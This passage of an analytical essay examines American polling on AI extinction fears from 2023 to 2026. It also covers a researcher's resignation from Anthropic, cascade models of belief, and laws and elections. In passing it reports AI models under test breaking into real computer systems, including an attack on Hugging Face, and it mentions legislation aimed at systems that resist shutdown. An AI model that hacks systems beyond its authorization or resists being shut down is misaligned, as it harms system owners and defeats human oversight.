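| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| The same within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
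| Extinction from AI is at least somewhat likely, with no time limit | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | About 67% |
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |

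The 9 percent from Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll and the 73 percent from Quinnipiac's 2026 poll measure different beliefs, so comparing them doesn't show that fear grew eightfold. The 9 percent expected humanity to end within ten years, while the 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival at some point.

Poll answers about whether AI doom is "likely" are hard to interpret without a date. In three results from the same month in 2023, the share calling it likely was 9 percent for the next ten years, 22 percent for the next fifty, and 44 percent when YouGov set no limit. The samples and answer options also differed, so the time limit isn't the only cause. In October 2025 YouGov asked another undated question for Yahoo, which Android Central (2025) reported under the headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day.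 Yet 61 percent of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A less intelligent machine could still destroy humanity, but stories of AI doom usually involve one smarter than people, so many respondents were probably agreeing with whatever sounded plausible when they read it.

"Concerned" poses a different problem because, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, people may use it to describe how probable they think an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can reasonably be very concerned, for the reasons Price gives, without feeling anxious. So Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72 percent of adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10 percent worried a lot.

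YouGov came closest to measuring fear itself in April 2026, when it asked people to pick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. Only 23 percent picked "scared", while 54 percent picked "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 31 percent "curious". Women were more likely than men to pick "scared", by 27 percent to 19 percent. In the same poll, 45 percent said they were concerned that AI would end the human race, so at least 22 percent of respondents had that concern but did not pick "scared".

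The same survey also tests the distraction hypothesis. After three years of warnings, concern about doom had not replaced Americans' concern about present harms. While 18 percent were very concerned about extinction, 63 percent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 45 percent about the replacement of human jobs and 37 percent about AI reinforcing societal biases. Bias ranked last of the 15 other outcomes on YouGov's list, yet twice as many people were very concerned about it as about extinction.

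The answer choices in a poll also affect its results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent high-quality surveys for Our World in Data because he distrusted any single one. When pollsters offer a neutral or mixed answer, many people choose it, as 37 percent did in Pew's survey, which leaves few to choose the positive one. Even so, all five surveys found more Americans negative about AI than positive, so the direction of opinion is much more certain than any particular percentage.

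A poll's description of AI may also change the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll a few months later, 48 percent did. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots, although the experiment on humanlike language found almost no effect from such wording. Rethink Priorities also gave people more levels of good and harm to choose from, so fewer probably chose the neutral answer.

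### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

By these figures, about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. They made up about 7 percent of those who expected extinction, while 5 or 6 percent of everyone else ranked AI highly. Rounding could change these shares a little, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no influence on whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

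Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls didn't reveal how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. Voters may also doubt that any politician could prevent extinction, or they may have said "likely" without meaning it. Rethink Priorities similarly found in 2023 that how much people worried about AI depended more on whether they expected it to be harmful overall than on whether they expected it to cause extinction.

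Low salience is a problem for the effect claim, because a legislator who wants votes has little reason to act on a belief that changes hardly anyone's priorities. It also makes it less likely that the public is panicking, since people in a panic don't usually rank the thing they fear below a long list of other problems. However, The Argument's poll took place three months before the warnings reached their largest audience.

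### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He wrote that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward a superintelligence that could improve itself. According to the Associated Press report *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026), he warned that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that could acquire real power and resources.

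Coxon's warning had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with the response to earlier departures. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote a post nearly identical to Coxon's, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew roughly 1 million views in two days. Coxon's warning drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and perhaps 100 times as many as Sharma's, although Leike was far better known in the field.

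View counts overstate how many people took in the message. A view only means a post appeared on a screen, one person can account for several views, and many of X's users live outside the United States. But these problems affect every post on X, so the gap between Coxon and Leike is still remarkable.

Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, agreed with Coxon. Later that week, Amodei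 called for a slowdown.

Hubinger's support matters more than the number of views because he knows what his team can and can't do, and because his estimate was unwelcome to a company preparing to sell shares. His 10 percent is still one person's judgment, but it covers a single decade, which makes it much more alarming than the AI researchers' 5 percent median for all future advances.

### What the polls found afterward

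In a Politico poll soon afterward, about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were almost certain of it. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), an Anadolu news agency report in The Express Tribune, linked the result to the warnings from industry figures. According to Landymore's headline, most Americans were "now terrified". But Politico had asked how great the risk was, not how people felt about it, and Landymore gives no earlier result to show that fear had grown.

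To tell whether opinion changed, we need questions that pollsters asked both before and after September 8. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March, although the summer's incidents and Coxon's post had come in between.

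In four polls from 2026, most respondents said AI was developing too fast. In January, 59 percent of voters said so in a Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share was 63 percent in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71 percent in May according to YouGov (2026). In October, a month after Coxon's post, it was 64 percent in a survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

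The question wording and answer options differed, so these figures don't form a proper series. For example, Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Among those with an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Still, the figures show no sign of a jump after September, and most Americans already wanted AI to slow down before Coxon spoke.

Support for a pause doesn't seem to have grown either. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of adults would support pausing some AI research, and YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support using its own versions of the question. In Politico's poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac gave people four options in September, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted to slow down. CBS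 News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific advances.

Fear of extinction probably rose, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their rise would add nearly five points to the national figure. Because YouGov compares September with 2023, its figures don't show how much of the rise came after Coxon's post.

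Other polls also show this divide. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Politico found a smaller gap, in which 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of destruction. In 2023, though, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to name AI as the most probable cause of extinction, by 6 percent to 3 percent.

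Everyone could read about the same incidents and resignation. If people had responded only to the evidence, we would expect conservatives to have moved at least a little. The difference suggests that people's views of technology companies, or of the politicians allied with them, affected how they reacted to the news.

### Why this warning spread

The explanation most favorable to the public's judgment is that people were reacting to the summer's incidents, in which AI models under test got into real computer systems. When Coxon wrote about systems that could hack anything, his readers had a recent example, which Leike's readers in 2024 did not. If the incidents made the difference, the alarm was partly a response to technical evidence. But in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, responded to one of these incidents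 with an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. The letter came sooner after the incident than Coxon's post and its signatories had far more authority, yet by Lichtenberg's account it had far less effect.

Lichtenberg gives most weight to hostility toward data centers. Several organizations that track opinion found that Americans, who had been evenly split on data centers, turned against them in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. By September, at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having a data center built nearby, which made data centers less popular than nuclear plants, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe and share the worst claims about it.

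This helps explain who was listening, but it explains much less about fear of extinction. In YouGov's April poll, taken just after opinion had turned against data centers, 45 percent were concerned about the end of the human race, only two points more than in June 2025. Opponents of data centers also have more immediate reasons. In a poll cited by RealClearPolling, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI's growth, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named lost jobs.

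Fear for jobs grew earlier. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Concern about extinction rose by eight points over roughly the same period, so growing negativity about AI in general may have caused both increases. But workers' fear for their own jobs has hardly changed. About 35 percent were concerned about losing work or pay to AI in July 2023, and 36 percent were in April 2026.

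Coxon also had the credibility of an insider who had given something up. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people who distrust executives may well believe an employee who accuses them. Only 26 percent told Politico that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. But credibility is not a full explanation, because Leike, Sharma and Hinton had also left AI companies and given similar warnings, and Hinton was much more eminent. The new element was how quickly colleagues who had stayed agreed with Coxon in public.

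None of these explanations accounts for the whole difference between 1 million views in February and 100 million in September, but they can work together. For example, a reader who is worried about jobs and annoyed about her electricity bill might hear of a rogue AI agent in July, then see an insider say in September that the companies are gambling with her life. The polls can't show which of these mattered most, and the reader herself probably couldn't tell.

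### How a claim gains belief by spreading

The remaining explanation is that a claim seems more plausible when people keep hearing it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an "availability cascade", after the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has seen six posts about rogue AI in a day can easily recall examples, so the danger feels likelier to her. She then mentions it to others, who find it easier to recall too.

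Kuran and Sunstein think the cascade also grows because people who know little about a subject take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and because people adjust what they say in public to win approval or avoid looking foolish. A senator who would once have risked ridicule for talking about killer machines may now risk more by dismissing them. Campaigners and journalists can deliberately speed up a cascade by choosing vivid cases.

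Economists have a simple model, called an information cascade, of the part of public fear that depends on evidence. Suppose an alarming claim is equally likely to be true or false. People judge it one after another, and each has a private clue that is right 60 percent of the time. Everyone can see whether earlier people endorsed or rejected the claim, but not their clues. A person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own clue.

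1. The first person has nothing else to go on, so she follows her clue. Suppose it favors the claim and she endorses it.
2. The second person can infer the first one's clue. If his own clue also favors the claim, he endorses it too. If it doesn't, the two clues cancel out and he follows his own.
3. If the first two both endorsed the claim, the third person knows of two clues in its favor. Even if her own clue points the other way, two against one makes the claim 60 percent likely to be true, so she endorses it.
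4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have endorsed the claim whatever her clue was. He is in the same position as she was and does the same, as does everyone after him.

A thousand endorsements then contain no more information than the first two, which give the claim a roughly 69 percent chance of being true. If all thousand people had revealed their clues instead, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

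The crowd may end up agreeing on the wrong answer. If the claim is false, the first two people both endorse it with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, and both reject it with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the crowd ends up endorsing a false claim is therefore 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31 percent.

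By the same calculation, a true claim has a 69 percent chance of producing a cascade in its favor and a 31 percent chance of being rejected because the first few people rejected it. A cascade in this model is more likely to amplify a true alarm than a false one, so calling the reaction to Coxon a cascade doesn't refute him. If doom talk spread by imitation in 2026, ridicule of it may have spread the same way in earlier years.

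Unlike the people in the model, real people don't take turns, some know much more than others, and a few enjoy disagreeing. Hubinger, Marks and Benton could judge Coxon's account from their own work, so their agreement is more informative than a million reposts by strangers. But they work for the same company and belong to much the same intellectual community, so their clues are less independent than the model assumes.

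The model does explain why two nearly identical warnings could have such different receptions. Cascades can start from trivial causes, such as the hour of a post or which large account shares it first. There may be no deep reason Coxon reached 100 million views and Sharma 1 million. Lichtenberg adds that cascades start more easily when the public is already hostile to data centers, and that they can make agreement look much wider than it is. That would fit the contrast between a week of enormous publicity and the barely changed answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life.

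Cascades are also fragile. The whole crowd relies on very few clues, so one piece of solid public evidence can reverse them. If the concern of September 2026 came mainly from repetition, it should fade once people talk about something else, as concern seems to have done between April 2023 and the end of 2024. If it came from what AI systems had done, it should last as long as they keep doing it. YouGov could help distinguish between these explanations by asking its old question several more times, though another incident would make the result harder to interpret.

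### The attack at Sam Altman's home

An attack at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, five months before Coxon resigned, led to a dispute over whether doom rhetoric had contributed to it. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may persuade himself that violence against them is self-defense. But predicting disaster is different from calling for violence, and the campaigners' stated remedy is for governments to halt the work.

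Polls and experiments about average opinion are little help in explaining a single attack. Tens of millions of Americans tell pollsters that they are concerned about extinction, and almost none of them attack anyone. But a message that is harmless to nearly everyone could still push one unstable person to violence. Finding out whether that happened in this case requires evidence about the attacker, such as what he or she had read and said beforehand. Even a proven link wouldn't show whether the warnings are true, though it would give the people who issue them a strong reason to condemn violence each time.

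## What governments did with the warnings

A few officials can do more about AI than the millions of people whose views pollsters measure, so a test of whether doom stories have an effect also has to include governments. Warnings of doom could lead governments to discuss extinction, change what a law requires, or neglect other problems, and any one of these can happen without the others. Bareis and colleagues argue that the narrative is already "materializing in policy decisions". Their examples include a speech to the European Parliament, Bengio's appointment to help write European guidance, a California bill, and Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump. But a speech is evidence only of discussion, the governor vetoed the bill, and Trump's administration later resisted AI regulation.

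### From one sentence to a summit

The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence extinction statement on May 30, 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it in full to the European Parliament on September 13. In that speech, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, also quoted it in October, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but he told people not to lose sleep over the risk.

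There is little doubt where the two leaders got their language, but von der Leyen's proposals were much milder than the sentence she quoted. She wanted Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and called for a global panel of scientists like the one that advises governments on climate change. She also offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers, which someone who expected doom is unlikely to have offered, because it would speed up AI development.

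The Bletchley Declaration left out the word "extinction", which earlier warnings had used, and a government could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) reports that the signatories included the United States and China. They agreed that advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, an account from ADS, a British aerospace and defense trade body. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they mentioned unintended problems of control as well as deliberate misuse.

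The program still leaned toward extreme risks. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics closely related to human extinction, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers explained that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and automation. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the purpose was to find next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the most advanced models.

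Some critics object to letting a few rich countries decide which catastrophe matters. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that people's idea of the worst AI future depends on their culture. They think a more realistic bad outcome is rules that serve wealthy countries and their companies but that everyone else has to accept. This is a good argument for including more countries in the decision, but it isn't evidence against the danger of extinction, which would also kill people in poor countries.

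Bletchley's most lasting effect was probably the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States each announced that week. The British one, AISI, later ran the tests that led to the July 2026 incident. The doom narrative therefore helped to create a source of technical evidence. Without that narrative, governments would surely still have discussed AI in 2023 because of ChatGPT, but they might have focused mainly on jobs, copyright and cheating in schools.

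### Who paid for the advice

Effective altruist money also paid for some of the people who advised legislators. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, had taken over a fellowship program that Open Philanthropy launched. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for majority leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

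| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Founding grant |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Salaries of the first group |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | Support for the group that later published the extinction statement |
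| RAND Corporation | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND Corporation | May 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |

These grants total about $121 million, but not all of it was for work on AI doom. CSET, which received $97 million, studies many questions about technology and national security, and some of its researchers emphasize present harms. The grants for AI risk alone are much smaller.

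Open Philanthropy publicly advertised the program's fully funded placements in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon presents itself as connecting technical experts and government offices that would otherwise not find each other. Its director told Politico that Horizon doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But a 2022 document said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said the program valued a range of views.

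In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and effective altruist, wrote that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He testified to a Senate panel that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney's remark is direct evidence that a warning frightened a legislator, but Congress did not pass a licensing law. Three years later Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen as saying that the only protections in the United States were voluntary.

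Since then AI companies' money has become more important. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for rules on advanced AI. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei personally gave money to a similar cause. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) Crozier (2026), writing in the Washington Examiner, makes the conservative version of the complaint that the people issuing the warnings stand to gain from them (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

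The movement's foundations also have a financial stake in the industry. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for much of the work of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public. Donors with such a stake have reasons both to warn about AI and to want AI companies to prosper, so the funding doesn't clearly encourage exaggeration.

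### What the laws ask for

The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the work altogether. No law in California or the European Union requires a pause or a halt. The table compares three texts that deal with catastrophic risk.

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" |
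|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 | In force; duties apply from August 2025 |
| Models covered | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
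| Main duties | Safety plan, outside audits, a way to shut the model down, liability for some harms | Published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

SB 1047 came closest to what the campaigners wanted, and the Center for AI Safety helped to draft it. Bareis and colleagues find the bill's framing alarmist because it targeted harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But a law meant to prevent a new kind of accident has to cover machines that nobody has built yet, even if that sounds like science fiction. In his veto message, Governor Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and didn't account for whether a system was making high-stakes decisions.

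Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed SB 53. It covers many of the same dangers as SB 1047, including AI that helps people make biological weapons or evades its developer's control. But it dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. It mostly requires developers to explain what they are doing about the dangers and report what goes wrong. The warnings clearly influenced which dangers the law covers, but had much less influence on what it makes companies do.

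The order of events in Europe weakens the case that the extinction statement produced the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such rules, but Parliament's committees had voted for rules on the models behind chatbots by May 11, 2023, nearly three weeks before the statement appeared. The warnings may have influenced the extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which negotiators added in December, after von der Leyen's speech and the Bletchley summit. However, after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy argued that November for letting developers of such models regulate themselves.

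The Act also covers many of the harms that critics accuse doomers of ignoring. It restricts AI in hiring, credit and policing, and its discussion of systemic risk mentions discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control. Bengio, a prominent doomer, later chaired one of the groups that wrote the guidance for developers. This gave him real influence over how companies apply the law, but legislators had already settled its main provisions.

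### Whether present harms lost out

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher looked for signs that attention to the risk of extinction had taken attention or money away from AI's present harms. The researcher examined new policies, internet searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to their organizations, and the history of environmentalism. The researcher felt closer to the people worried about extinction.

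None of the five showed much displacement. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights in the months after the open letters. Several ethics advocates, including Emily Bender, gained followers faster. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, about 65 percent more per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

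The researcher used the search data to estimate roughly how searches for other topics changed as interest in extinction rose, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in extinction, while searches for copyright fell by about the same amount. A standard deviation measures how much a figure usually varies, so both effects are fairly small. Searches for copyright still grew over the whole period, so other causes may have increased them quickly while interest in extinction slowed their growth.

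This is weak evidence, as the researcher admitted. A lawsuit or a film could affect several kinds of search at once, and six months is too short to see how foundations respond. Swoboda and colleagues also doubted the distraction hypothesis, but they used some of the same grant figures, so their analysis is not fully independent. The researcher eventually decided that the question mattered less than how large the risks are, since people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little reason to argue about distraction.

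The distraction hypothesis is stronger as a claim about lawmakers' time than about money or public concern. A foundation can raise more money and a voter can worry about two things, but if a Senate office has only one employee who understands AI, the hours she spends on licensing are hours she can't spend on biased hiring software. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that people in Congress felt they would get "one shot" at AI before Congress turned to other issues. If so, a successful campaign about extinction would use up that chance, even if public concern about bias was rising. Counting grants and bills wouldn't reveal this effect, because most bills never become law.

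Some British legislators thought this had happened in their country. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee thought the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety, and it considered an existential catastrophe highly unlikely within ten years. It had taken evidence for months, which gives its judgment some weight. But it also worried that Britain would miss the economic benefits of AI, a concern that has little to do with bias or discrimination. Its ten-year judgment deserves less weight now, because AI has since advanced faster than most forecasts predicted and models under test have attacked real computer systems.

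### The retreat of 2025

If talk of doom had been drawing attention away from AI's present harms, those harms should have received more attention once governments lost interest in doom. The events of 2025 were a rough test of this. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The French hosts had already dropped "safety" from the event's name, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its final statement. India called the next summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

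The institutes changed their names too. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. When the British government announced the new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. The institute kept studying loss of control, as its 2026 reports show, so the change took more attention away from bias than from extinction.

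In Washington, efforts to address current harms from AI and efforts to address catastrophic risks suffered together. Biden's order had covered fraud and discrimination as well as dangerous models, and revoking it ended both parts. House Republicans then voted for a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, which would have blocked laws against biased hiring software as well as laws like SB 53. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which punishes people who publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. But its sponsors had introduced it in 2024, when extinction was still widely discussed.

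This is evidence against a simple trade-off between addressing extinction and addressing bias. Trump's officials opposed most regulation of AI, whatever harm it addressed, so the two concerns competed mainly with economic growth and the race against China rather than with each other. The evidence is limited, though, because a government that cared about bias but not about extinction might have used the freed time differently, and nobody has observed one.

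### The return of 2026

Congress began to discuss superintelligence seriously again in late summer 2026. In the week before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would forbid developers to create systems that surpass human thinking and can resist being shut down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for nearly the same thing. The title of another proposal that year, the AI Kill Switch Act, refers to the same fear that people might be unable to turn a system off.

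Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked over 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans. The firm published the results the day after Coxon's post, so it had probably done most of the interviews before the post appeared.

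The poll probably overstates support for a ban. It combined a temporary pause and a permanent ban in one question, so someone who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. When Quinnipiac offered more choices that month, more people wanted to slow down than to stop. Many of the 68 percent may simply have wanted the government to do something.

Politicians reacted to Coxon quickly. Casar called the situation an emergency and demanded hearings. Ted Cruz, who can hold hearings as chair of the Senate committee responsible for technology policy, told a reporter that the risk was "scary as hell". But his committee had none on AI scheduled for the next four months, according to Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, quoted in Common Dreams.

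The administration mostly attacked those who gave the warnings. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could limit the harm. Michael was not neutral, because his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models and had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work elsewhere. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

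Officials also linked fear of AI to the effective altruism movement. In mid-September, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way to discredit fear of AI before it could lead to legislation. Gebru and Torres had criticized the movement from the left because they wanted AI companies to be more tightly controlled.

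The administration soon began to respond to the danger, however. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report that a new Super Intelligence Force had held its first meeting by mid-October. It commissioned a report on AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Michael himself to set up a system for reporting incidents. A government can want reports of incidents such as an AI agent breaking into computers without believing that AI could cause extinction.

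### What voters decided in November

In the midterm elections of November 3, the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Polls differ on how much AI contributed. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and Reason titled its article on the election *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But when the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1 percent, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

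The two results are compatible. A voter can call the cost of living, corruption and data centers all major factors, but she will probably name the cost of living when a pollster asks what drove her vote. NBC also combined AI and data centers, so someone angry about her electricity bill counts in the 56 percent even if she has never thought about superintelligence. Buchanan's respondents did include AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

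Voters were much clearer about data centers. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the discussion that Mills reports, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. People in Buchanan's focus groups complained about "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities against having a data center in the community.

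Some of the evidence that Republicans lost seats because of AI is weaker than it looks. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their support for AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were "boosters". But if 80 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the results. The count was also incomplete, because Democrats eventually flipped more than 40 House seats.

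Campaign money is also hard to interpret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and investors, including Anthropic, had given over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry. According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on candidates by November 6. Groups favoring lighter rules spent $27.9 million of it, and groups favoring safety rules or campaigning against the industry's power spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future, the main group against regulation, lost all three competitive races that Gage lists. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money in close races went to losing candidates.

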